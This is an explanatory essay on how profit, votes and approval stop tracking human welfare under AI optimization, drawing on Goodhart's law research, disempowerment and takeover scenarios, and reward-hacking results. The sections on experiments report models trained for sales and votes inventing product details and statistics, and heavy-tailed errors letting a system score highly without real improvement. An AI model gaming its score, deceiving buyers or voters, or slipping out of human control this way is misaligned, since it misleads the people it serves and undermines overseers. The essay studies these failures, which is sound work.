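# How Money and Influence Can Stop Tracking Human Interests as AI Takes Over

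## What money and influence stand for

People treat money, popularity and political influence as both signs and tools. A company's profit suggests that its customers got something they wanted, and a politician's popularity suggests that voters feel well served. Anyone with money, a following or a vote can also change some of what happens. Both uses depend on conditions that have mostly held while humans did the work, bought the goods and staffed the offices. Researchers increasingly study what happens to those conditions as AI systems take over more of the producing, spending, creating and deciding.

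In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described one way such systems could fail. The essay lists pairs of similar goals, one easy to measure and the other hard. For example, persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and a fall in reported crime is easier to measure than a fall in actual crime. In the last pair, "wealth on paper" is easier to measure than "effective control over resources".

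Christiano illustrates that pair with investors who "own" (his quotation marks) shares in ever more profitable corporations. Some of them try to spend the profits on changing the world. Eventually the spending changes nothing, and their advisers manipulate them into thinking that it did. The investors still have their shares, but they have lost effective control. Effective control is the ability to bring about what one intends, and it differs from legal title or formal office. Christiano gives no data or date for the scenario. It is useful mainly because it separates ownership from control, which most people with money have never had to distinguish.

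### Proxies, targets and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something people measure or pursue in place of what they want, such as profit in place of value to customers. The target is what the proxy should stand for. M(s) is the proxy's score in a state of the world s, and G(s) is how good that state is by the target. A regulator or manager who cannot observe G has to act on M, which works as long as M and G rise and fall together across the reachable states. Optimization pressure is how hard a person, an institution or an AI system searches for a higher M, and over how many options. A wider search is more likely to end in a state where nobody has checked that M and G agree.

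Christiano gives the example of a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behavior and search it for whatever would persuade him. Both methods suit any goal whose results can be measured quickly. Neither helps Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because trials can't measure that. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between measurable goals and other goals, because it allows enormous numbers of strategies to be tried, which helps only when the results can be measured. He expects people to keep up for a while by spotting bad proxies, improving them and adding restrictions. Later, he expects the system to become too complex for unaided human reasoning, so that people have to find even these fixes by trial and error, using something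 measurable as the target.

The observation that measures become unreliable when used as targets is much older than machine learning and is usually named after Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted without a byline on a central-banking blog and apparently written by Goodhart, describes its origin. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target a monetary aggregate, one of several measures of the money in an economy. Each country tended to pick the aggregate with the most stable past relationship to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would explain some of this, but the breakdown was worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked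 that even a regular statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control something.

He meant it half as a joke. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. The reposted account gives reasons why the line kept proving true. People change their behavior to meet a target. The authorities who set the target want to claim success, so they may also change their own behavior, or ignore manipulation when they notice it.

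Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how governments evaluate social programs, had been saying something similar, in some versions as early as 1969. He argued that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and the more the number will distort the activity it was supposed to track. Where police departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to a longer list of unsolved burglaries, quite possibly including some he had not committed. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their quotas were set by weight and the smallest when they were set by number. Campbell also noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count was protected by elaborate precautions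 and the census by hardly any. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while the census at that time decided very little. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the Chicago comparison suggests that the stakes attached to a number can matter more than the safeguards around it.

The wording that most people now know, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's (1997) rather than Goodhart's or Campbell's. It appears in *‘Improving ratings’*, an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities. *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's open scholarship glossary, gives the page as 308. Strathern's example was that the more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less the degree distinguishes one student from another.

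Nearly fifty years after Sydney, Goodhart returned to the subject in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper considers a prediction model trained on clean data and then applied to people who can alter, at a cost, the characteristics it uses. If that cost rises with the square of the alteration, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights that the model gives to the characteristics. The weights are squared because a heavier weight gives people more reason to alter a characteristic and also makes each alteration move the prediction further. Other theorists had already split the law into several formal variants in 2018, according to why the proxy and target separate.

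### Measure and means

People can use profit and GDP (gross domestic product, the value of a country's output) to measure welfare, and wealth, fame and votes to influence events. This difference matters because better statistics can fix a faulty measure but can't give people back control they have lost.

Money can fail as a measure of how well people are doing while still working as a means of buying things. In the magazine article *GDP has lost its usefulness as a measure of real growth*, Charles Goodhart and David Goodhart (2024) imagine a middle-aged person who gives up full-time work to look after an elderly relative at home. GDP falls by part of what the carer used to produce and by the fees that a care home would have charged. They argue that in most such cases the relative is much happier, and that the state saves around £50,000 a year if it would otherwise have paid for the care.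 The household has less money, but each pound still buys what it did.

The gap is large. According to the British household accounts that the article cites, including unpaid work in the home would have raised GDP for 2016 by £1.24 trillion, or 63 percent. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation acknowledges in *Beyond GDP* that GDP leaves out unpaid care for a relative but includes trade in illicit drugs.

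So far this is only an omission, and it would exist even if no government had ever cared about growth. Goodhart's law applies when governments try to raise GDP. Goodhart and Goodhart point out that when a household with one earner and a homemaker becomes one with two earners and a paid childminder, three jobs replace one, and GDP rises whether or not anyone is better off. They accuse Britain's main parties of pursuing this kind of growth, with more than £4 billion of extra childcare spending for an estimated 60,000 additional full-time-equivalent jobs. They argue for paying families a home care allowance instead, relying on polls about what mothers of young children would prefer. A reader who doubts the polls, or who thinks paid work gives women an independence that the polls miss, can still accept their point about GDP.

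Money can also fail as a means of getting what people want while still working as a measure of value. In a variation on Christiano's investors, suppose that the companies in one investor's portfolio make money only by selling things customers are glad to have, and that she lives comfortably on the dividends. Profit is then a fair sign of value to customers, and her wealth is a fair sign of her comfort. She spends a tenth of her wealth on cleaning up a river. Her advisers send her photographs of a clean river, but the river is as dirty as before. No economic statistic, however well designed, would detect this, because everything it records is true.

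Public office can stop working as a means to an end in much the same way. Christiano describes military leaders in a heavily automated force who issue an order and find that the force ignores it. They still hold their rank, and they may have no reason to suspect a problem until they give that order.

### Human interests and effective control

Here, "human interests" means how well people's lives go, judged by their own considered preferences unless another standard is named. This is distinct from control, although a loss of control is sometimes also a loss of welfare. A population could do very well by this standard while controlling nothing, as the residents of a generous and well-run institution might. People in full control of their affairs have also often made bad choices.

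*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, and power-to is the ability to undertake a broad range of actions. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions has power over the players, but does not disempower them if he acts with the team's consent and for its benefit. When power-over is illegitimate, Bales calls the result domination. He calls it incapacitation when people lose the power to build a good life, which includes finding food and shelter and forming social connections, and disenfranchisement when humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilization.

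In these terms, the well-kept population is disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Writers on AI draw a similar distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but steer a shrinking share of the whole, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Bales writes about takeover, where AI systems actively seize power, and concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extremely strong forms of power, a prospect he considers speculative. His definitions also apply to slower routes, because they describe where people end up regardless of how they got there.

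Human interests and human control can't be fully separated, for two reasons. First, control helps protect interests. Bales observes that many of the decisions that bear on human survival currently rest with people who care whether humanity survives, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard. A population without control stays comfortable only as long as whoever has control keeps it comfortable. Second, an AI system that shapes what people want could leave them satisfied with almost anything, which is why the definition of human interests refers to considered preferences. How much a preference can be shaped and still count as considered is a hard question that nobody has settled.

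Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step, without a sudden AI takeover. Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment would be bad, remarking only that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. Others have argued that it could be good. One critic of the hypothesis compares humanity's position to that of the aristocracy in the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence, but because the economy was growing, individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off, and a great many other people became better off. If AI systems turn out to be moral patients, beings whose welfare counts for its own sake, then a flourishing AI civilization could be worth having even if humans controlled little of it. People would hold property under law and trade with AI systems, much as retirees live on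 their savings and pensions.

The replies focused mainly on the word "law". One critic asked what humans would have to trade once machines did nearly everything better, and whether chimpanzees could ever have bound humans with a legal mechanism. The analogy is vulnerable here because aristocrats lived under the same courts as factory owners, who needed property to be secure for their own sake. Whether AI systems would need human property to be secure is an open question. The argument also depends on AI systems having welfare. If they have none, there are no new beneficiaries to weigh against the old ones. Still, the argument establishes that "failure" is not a neutral description of the change. By the standard of human interests, relative disempowerment is a failure only if people's lives get worse or become precarious, or if people want control for its own sake, as many plausibly do. By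 an impartial standard that includes AI systems, the same events might be an improvement. Christiano, who is far more worried, accepts that there is legitimate argument about whether the purposes of AI systems would be so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

### Two ways for the links to break

Proxy failure happens when optimization keeps raising the proxy while the target gets worse. A company trying to raise its profit usually starts with better products and lower costs, which customers like. As those options run out, or as a more powerful search finds cheaper ones, its next increase in profit may come from confusing its customers or winning over its regulator. Christiano expects profit-seeking by AI to end mostly in manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. This can happen without ill will if there is a score to optimize and enough options to search.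 It can also happen in a company that depends entirely on human customers, if they cannot tell what they are getting.

Loss of dependence happens when an institution no longer needs people's work, spending or consent, so it can succeed without serving them. Employers have had to offer wages and tolerable conditions because they needed workers, and governments have had reason to keep taxpayers productive and reasonably content because they needed revenue. If machines supply the work and the revenue, an institution could know exactly how well people are doing and still gain nothing by helping them. Dependence also limits how far a bad proxy can drift, because workers quit and customers leave when an institution serves them badly. An institution that no longer needs either could pursue a faulty measure for much longer before the error hurt it.

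## How optimization breaks a proxy

A proxy can stop tracking its target for several reasons, some much more damaging than others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper's basic model, a regulator accepts only states of the world in which the proxy exceeds a threshold, and a higher threshold means more optimization pressure.

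### The four variants

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the target plus random noise. Suppose a fund wants to back the companies that do the most for their customers, so it picks the most profitable ones. The companies at the very top usually have both excellent products and good luck, so their profits overstate what they do for customers.

The overstatement is easy to calculate if value to customers and luck are independent and normally distributed. Suppose both average 0 across companies, value has a variance of 1, and luck has a variance of v. A company with a profit score of m then has an expected value to customers of m/(1 + v). With a score of 4, its expected value is 3.2 if v is 0.25, but only 0.8 if v is 4. The fund's picks will be worth less to customers than their scores suggest, but picking high scores does no harm, because expected value still rises with m. This variant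 doesn't amount to proxy failure on its own, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some noise.

In the extremal variant, people learn how the proxy relates to the target under ordinary conditions, and the search for a higher score then moves outside those conditions. Sometimes their model was too simple from the start. Suppose, for example, that a company with profit p gives its customers value of p − 0.01p³. Among companies with profits between 0 and 2, the second term is at most 0.08, so an analyst would reasonably conclude that value equals profit. But value peaks at about 3.8, when profit is near 5.8, and falls to zero when profit reaches 10.

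The relationship between a proxy and what it stands for can also change abruptly, in which case even a perfect understanding of the ordinary range would not help. For example, companies might earn profits of up to 10 by pleasing customers, but be able to earn more only by capturing their regulator. A company that did this to raise its profit from 10 to 12 might lower its value to customers from 10 to 4. Christiano's prediction that profit-seeking AI will end in manipulation and regulatory capture is easiest to understand as a claim about this kind of change, because it concerns strategies outside the range in which people learned to trust profit.

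In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship. Satisfied customers write good reviews and good reviews bring in revenue, so revenue is a sign of satisfaction. If the company writes the reviews itself, revenue rises but satisfaction doesn't. Acting on a common cause can have a similar effect. Prosperity makes a government popular and also makes people better off. If the government held prosperity steady, its popularity would still vary with scandals and speeches, but those changes would be a poor guide to how people were doing. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that none of this requires a mistake; the company may fully understand how reviews work.

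In the adversarial variant, somebody with different goals exploits the regulator's reliance on the proxy. Suppose a government wants to hear from campaign groups that help many people, so it consults the ones with the most public support. Support also depends on skill at publicity. A lobbying firm that wants a tax break funds groups that are both good at publicity and friendly to the tax break. Even if publicity skill was unrelated to views on tax across all groups, the two go together among the funded groups, so a government that selects groups for their support also favors groups that want the tax break. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, the regulator's measure is its goal plus some other factor X (publicity skill in this example), and the adversary selects for its own goal multiplied by X.

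Regulators can also create adversaries by paying for a good score. The French colonial government in Hanoi paid people for rat tails as proof that they had killed rats. Tailless rats were soon running around the city, presumably because people had released them to breed, and some people set up rat farms. The neuroscientist Oliver Braganza tells the story in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), an interview about a general theory of proxy failure that he developed with Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell and Dakota McCoy.

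Four researchers collected cases from economics, education, biology and AI research, and concluded that using a proxy always creates pressure that drives the proxy away from its goal, though other forces may hold that pressure in check. This can happen without anyone cheating. According to one theory, a large tail was once a useful sign of a peacock's fitness, so peahens preferred large tails, and tails grew until the burden of carrying them outweighed the advantage in mating.

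Braganza lists market competition among the forces that limit proxy failure. A company whose internal targets lead it to make unusable products will go out of business, and its managers know this. But he adds that profit and consumption are themselves proxies for welfare. Competition can keep a company's sales targets in line with its profits even if those profits don't track welfare. He thinks economies need measures such as carbon taxes to bring profits in line with welfare.

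### When luck can be enormous

The normal distribution is a mild assumption, because it makes extreme luck very rare. Financial returns, however, are heavy-tailed, which means the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy tails can change the outcome completely. If two independent quantities add up to an enormous total and one has a much heavier tail than the other, the likeliest explanation is that the heavier-tailed one is enormous. So if luck has a much heavier tail than value to customers, the companies with the most extreme profits are the luckiest ones. As the fund raises its threshold without limit, the expected value of the companies it picks returns to the average for all companies, as if it had picked at random. If the tail of luck is light enough and value has no upper bound,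 expected value instead rises without limit, as it does in the formula m/(1 + v).

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces how the expected target changes as selection on the proxy gets stronger. In one case, the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law, a particularly heavy-tailed distribution. Selecting for a higher proxy raises the expected target at first, but then the expected target drops sharply and ends up near its unselected average. Among the top scorers, the proxy and the target even become negatively correlated. When the error, or luck, follows a power law, a company that needs a lot of luck to pass the threshold tends to overshoot it by a lot. Worse companies need more luck to pass, so among the companies that pass, the worse ones tend to have higher scores.

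They warn that if the correlation between proxy and target is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That means taking at least the top 49 percent when the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14 percent when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These numbers are hard to take literally because the analysis behind them assumes that the error is small overall and that the target is bounded. An error that lowers the correlation to 0.9 is not small. When the target is heavy-tailed too, harm may not begin until selection is much stronger. In one such case, the error varied only 1/256 as much as the target, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang found harm only when selection reached about the top one in four million. If the target's tail is heavier than the error's, stronger selection keeps helping.

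For money, much depends on whether the real differences between companies are more extreme than the errors in measuring them. A few companies may really have done thousands of times more for their customers than a typical company. That possibility also makes capping the score a risky solution. Kwa and colleagues observe that a trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses, which may matter most.

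Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems not to hold in practice. Suppose fraudulent companies can report almost any profit and honest ones cannot. The highest reported profits will then come mostly from frauds, and a fund that picks the companies reporting them will do worse than one that picks at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme case in which the tail of the error gets thicker as the target gets worse. As selection tightens, the target's expected value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the target.

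A lighter tail in the error does not always help. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) covers a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the target. Optimization then drives the target toward zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. One therefore has to know both how large the errors can get and at which values of the target they occur.

### Leaving things out

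A proxy can be perfectly accurate about what it covers and still omit other things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. A person cares about several attributes of the world. More of each is better, and each has a minimum value. A constraint limits how much she can have overall, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. She cannot change the world herself, so a robot does it for her, pursuing a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

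Their first theorem is that if the robot's search settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute were still above its lower bound. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed budget to increase an attribute that the proxy does count. That would raise the proxy, so the search could not have settled.

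Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the website optimizes this proxy, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The gains eventually turn into losses whichever two attributes the designers choose.

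As another example, suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The best allocation is 5 each, a total of 20. The proxy is highest at about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and zero for the other two, a total of about 14.1. A robot moving from the starting allocation to the one that maximizes the proxy could pass through the best allocation on the way, but it would have no reason to stop there because the proxy could still increase.

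The first theorem does not establish that the final state is bad, since the omitted attributes might hardly matter. The second theorem adds a condition called compactness, which concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource limit, ignoring lower bounds on the attributes, and are at least as good as some level u. Compactness requires that, for every u, moving far enough in any direction leads out of this set, because the world either exceeds the resource limit or becomes worse than u. Diminishing returns tend to make this true. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy can bring true value to or below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

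### Neth's objections

The proviso about how far an attribute can fall matters a great deal. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), shows this with an example that has only two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can be below zero, and the feasible states are those where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. True value is x + y, which is highest when both are about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximizing it pushes y down to 0 and x up to about 4.25.

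Pursuing the proxy lowers true value from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if the world starts at (2, 2), so in the second case it is better than doing nothing. The example satisfies compactness in both cases. Beauty can't go below zero, which limits the damage.

However, comparing only the start and the end shows a small improvement and misses a much larger loss along the way. A search that begins at (2, 2) and raises x while there is still room can reach (4, 2), which is worth 6, before it has to reduce y. From there, true value falls to 4.25.

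Neth concludes that compactness is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee that optimization will make things worse than they were, and too strong, because it rules out any measure of true value that has a floor. Every feasible state is at least as good as the floor, so the set of states at least that good extends forever in some direction and isn't compact. But a proxy can still fail when true value has a floor. Neth shows this by using an S-shaped curve to squeeze x + y into the range between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the states keep the same order, and maximizing x still leads to the same bad outcome.

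He proposes two other conditions, Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximizing the proxy never leads to the best state. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. It implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started. In Neth's example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2).

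Both conditions require less of true value than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. So a reader who doubts that human welfare can be put on a numerical scale can still accept both conditions.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. This is an empirical claim, and it probably holds in some places more than others. A comfortable society with clean air, free time and functioning courts has much to lose from an institution that pursues only output. A very poor society may be closer to (2, 2), and its people might reasonably accept an institution that pursues only growth, at least for a while.

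He also defines two measures of the loss from using a proxy. The ideal loss is the gap in value between the best feasible state and the state that maximizes the proxy, which is about 2.4 in his example. The actual loss is the gap in value between today's state and the state that maximizes the proxy. It is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25 from (2, 2), where maximizing the proxy improves things. Finding out what people really value and then pursuing it is worthwhile if it costs less than the ideal loss, so a better measure can be worth paying for even where the existing one has improved things.

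### Money as a correlate and as a means

Ad revenue was one of several things the website's designers wanted. Most people want money only for what it can buy or what tends to come with it.

Neth shows that the first theorem also covers a proxy that is only correlated with the target. The proof requires only that the proxy rises with every feature it counts, so true value could depend on x alone and the proxy on y alone. Suppose that useful charities tended to be famous while nobody was maximizing fame, and that donors then start giving to whichever charity is most famous. Because hours are limited, a charity that responds by spending all of them on publicity has no time left for its work, and its fame no longer goes with usefulness.

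Treating a means as an end can be harmful as well as wasteful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which is worth 0. If it tries to leave, it has a small chance at each step of reaching an instrumental state, which is worth −1. From there it can go straight to a terminal state with a large prize, and then it returns to the common state. The best policy is always to move on. But if the designer of the agent's reward gives some credit for reaching the instrumental state because it leads to the prize, the agent can stay there indefinitely, collecting credit while really losing 1 at every step. This is the worst possible result, and Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight credit is enough to cause it if the prize is large and leaving the common state takes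 long enough.

Suppose the prize is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 per step. An agent that always moves on from the instrumental state earns a true reward of about 0.97 per step. If the faulty reward counts the instrumental state as 5 instead of −1, moving on scores about 1.03 per step and staying in it scores 5, so the agent stays.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable. Some states have a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others lead toward those states, are easy to revisit and give well below average reward themselves. They study the training of AI systems, but saving money has both properties to some degree. A person can save a little every week, often by doing work she dislikes, for something that may happen once in a lifetime. An AI assistant that learned her goals from her choices would observe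 her choosing money again and again. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning from choices goes wrong in this situation. It treats the appeal of what a choice leads to as the appeal of the choice itself, so an assistant trained this way might keep her saving forever.

### Optimizing less

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy would be a real gain, but this is hard when nobody has a full list of what the proxy omits. The person could instead keep changing the proxy. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy. The person's safest course is then to switch the robot off at once.

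If the robot never wastes resources, she can guarantee some improvement by always basing the proxy on the attributes that currently add the most true value for the resources they use. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a little more beauty uses only a quarter as much of the budget as a little more happiness, so that would be a good moment to switch the proxy from happiness (x) to beauty (y). The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If she can also keep the omitted attributes constant, the process ends in the best feasible state.

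Neth objects that a person who could measure every attribute, and how much each one matters, would not need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding approach he calls "chill optimization", which requires only that people can tell whether life is getting better or worse overall. They pursue the best proxy they can think of, and if life gets worse, they stop and look for a better one. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since things might get worse immediately.

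Neth recognizes that even that is a lot to ask. The damage may appear years later, and things may be getting worse for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster. If an AI system is doing the optimizing, it also has to let people switch it off. Neth doesn't think more consistent preferences would avoid the problem either, because an agent can have perfectly consistent preferences and still pursue something terrible.

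Using several proxies at once helps, particularly if they measure different aspects of the target. But people then discover an aspect that none of the proxies covers and add another one. In the University of Bonn interview, Braganza calls this process the "proxy treadmill". Each added proxy also creates more administrative work. Braganza's father worked in a hospital for many years and watched the administrative staff grow relative to the medical staff, as paperwork took up time meant for patients.

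Another option is to limit how hard the system searches. Suppose an AI system picks at random from the top 1 percent of the strategies that human managers might plausibly have chosen, ranked by expected profit, instead of choosing the strategy with the highest expected profit. If a random choice among all of those plausible strategies would do harm h on average, then a random choice from the top 1 percent does at most 100h on average, even if every harmful strategy is in that top 1 percent. Choosing the single best-scoring strategy has no comparable limit. The limit is still loose, and a company that accepts it may lose business to a rival that doesn't. If the error is heavy-tailed, the selected strategies may also be no better than average, in which case the search achieves nothing.

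To limit optimization, developers usually penalize a language model for departing from its original behavior while they train it to score highly on a learned measure of human approval. They measure the departure by KL divergence, which compares how likely the new and original versions are to give each response. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error in the score is heavy-tailed, a model can obtain an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence and no real improvement.

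Suppose, for example, that under the original behavior the chance of a score above x is 1/x². A system that gets a score above 1,000 in 1 percent of cases, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 20 at a divergence of about 0.08. If it instead gets a score above 1,000,000 in 0.001 percent of cases, its average rises by the same amount at a divergence of only about 0.00015. A penalty on divergence therefore favors rarer and more extreme exploitation of the error. The publicly available reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, so this may not describe current training, but profits and audience sizes could be heavy-tailed.

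According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found that penalizing differences in actions can be ineffective, and proposed penalizing differences in how often the system visits each state instead. Their proposal makes sense for correlated proxies, because a small change in what a system does can take it to states where the correlation no longer holds. For example, a trading system could make the same trades as before on all but one day and still bankrupt its owner on that day. Kwa and colleagues reply that their result also applies to KL divergence between visited states, so penalizing differences in states rather than actions does not remove the weakness if the penalty still uses KL divergence.

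### From the model to an economy

Neth states that his results concern only the long run. The theorems describe where a search ends, but not its route or speed. Starting from (2, 2), an institution could raise x for a century before it had to reduce y, or it could destroy y in the first week. Estimating the speed would require a model of how companies, governments and AI systems search, which the theorems do not include.

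An economy also differs from the model, in which a single optimizer pursues one proxy and causes everything that happens. In an economy, companies compete for profit, governments change the rules, and workers and customers can leave. If a factory loses workers when conditions are bad, working conditions affect its profit, so they are not an omitted attribute in the model's sense, even if the owner cares only about money. They become an omitted attribute when the factory no longer needs workers.

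Neth's example also leaves out growth. Its feasible set never changes, but new technology can expand it. If the limit on 2^x + 2^y rose above 65, x could exceed 6 even with y at 0, and a world with no beauty could be worth more than the original world at (3, 3). Similarly, an economy that AI made much more productive could leave people better off than they are today while neglecting almost everything its institutions didn't measure. This depends on true value being the sum of x and y, so that enough happiness can make up for any loss of beauty. Gains elsewhere may not make up for some losses. If true value were the smaller of x and y, growth wouldn't raise it while y stayed at 0.

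## What AI systems do when rewarded for sales, votes and approval

Experiments with simulated customers and voters, along with records of how real users rated AI systems, give some idea of how these systems raise a score and whom they harm by doing so. The proxies they were scored on include sales, votes, a bank balance, thumbs-up ratings and coding tests.

### Training for sales, votes and likes

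El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to appeal to simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated twenty people who read two versions of each text and chose the more appealing one.

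El and Zou used two training methods. The first taught a model to write texts like the ones that most of the audience had chosen. The second also taught it to predict the audience's comments on both versions. They then had trained and untrained models compete over new products, candidates and articles. Without any effect from training, each side would win half the time, so the gain is the number of percentage points above 50. A stronger model, GPT-4o, separately checked the texts for deception. The second method gave these results:

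| Task and fault | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
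| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The share of campaign speeches with populist language also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent. The 14 percent is a relative increase, equal to about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand. The abstract's election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method, and they are the most striking in the paper. Qwen's posts became more popular while the share flagged for disinformation nearly tripled.

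"Disinformation" here means only numbers or statistics that the source did not contain, as judged by GPT-4o. This test could flag an accurate figure from elsewhere and miss a lie with no numbers in it. In one example, a post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article had reported at least 78. The test for misrepresentation was broader and covered unfair or deceptive commercial conduct. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and mostly agreed with them.

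The simulated customers read the pitches but not the product description, so a false claim that a case was silicone could win a sale with no risk of losing one for being false. This made truth an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. Real customers can return the case or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrications and so reduce the effect. Their result applies best to claims that people can't easily check.

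The results also depended partly on the audience. El and Zou had taken the audience's personalities from a collection that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When they replaced these characters with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the trained models still won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18 percent and populist language by 19 percent. But disinformation in the elections task did not change, and posts encouraging unsafe behavior became slightly less common. With the original audience, Llama's posts had also become more popular while containing less disinformation, so training for approval evidently doesn't have to increase every kind of deception.

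The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2 percent of 925 choices between pitches for the same product. The statistical test treated these choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people and 49 products, so the result is less certain than it looks. It is also unclear whether people preferred the trained pitches because of the invented details, and nobody measured whether buyers would have been better off. A pitch that explains a product more clearly and occasionally invents a detail might still help customers on balance. The experiment therefore shows that pursuing a proxy can have harmful side effects, but it does not establish proxy failure.

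A safeguard in OpenAI's training service blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o mini on the election task, but the service allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Running a business for its bank balance

An AI agent that runs a whole business has many more ways to raise its score than a model that writes one paragraph. The company Andon Labs tests such agents on a simulated vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages stock, prices and supplier negotiations for a simulated year, and its headline score is the average of five runs. The agent starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

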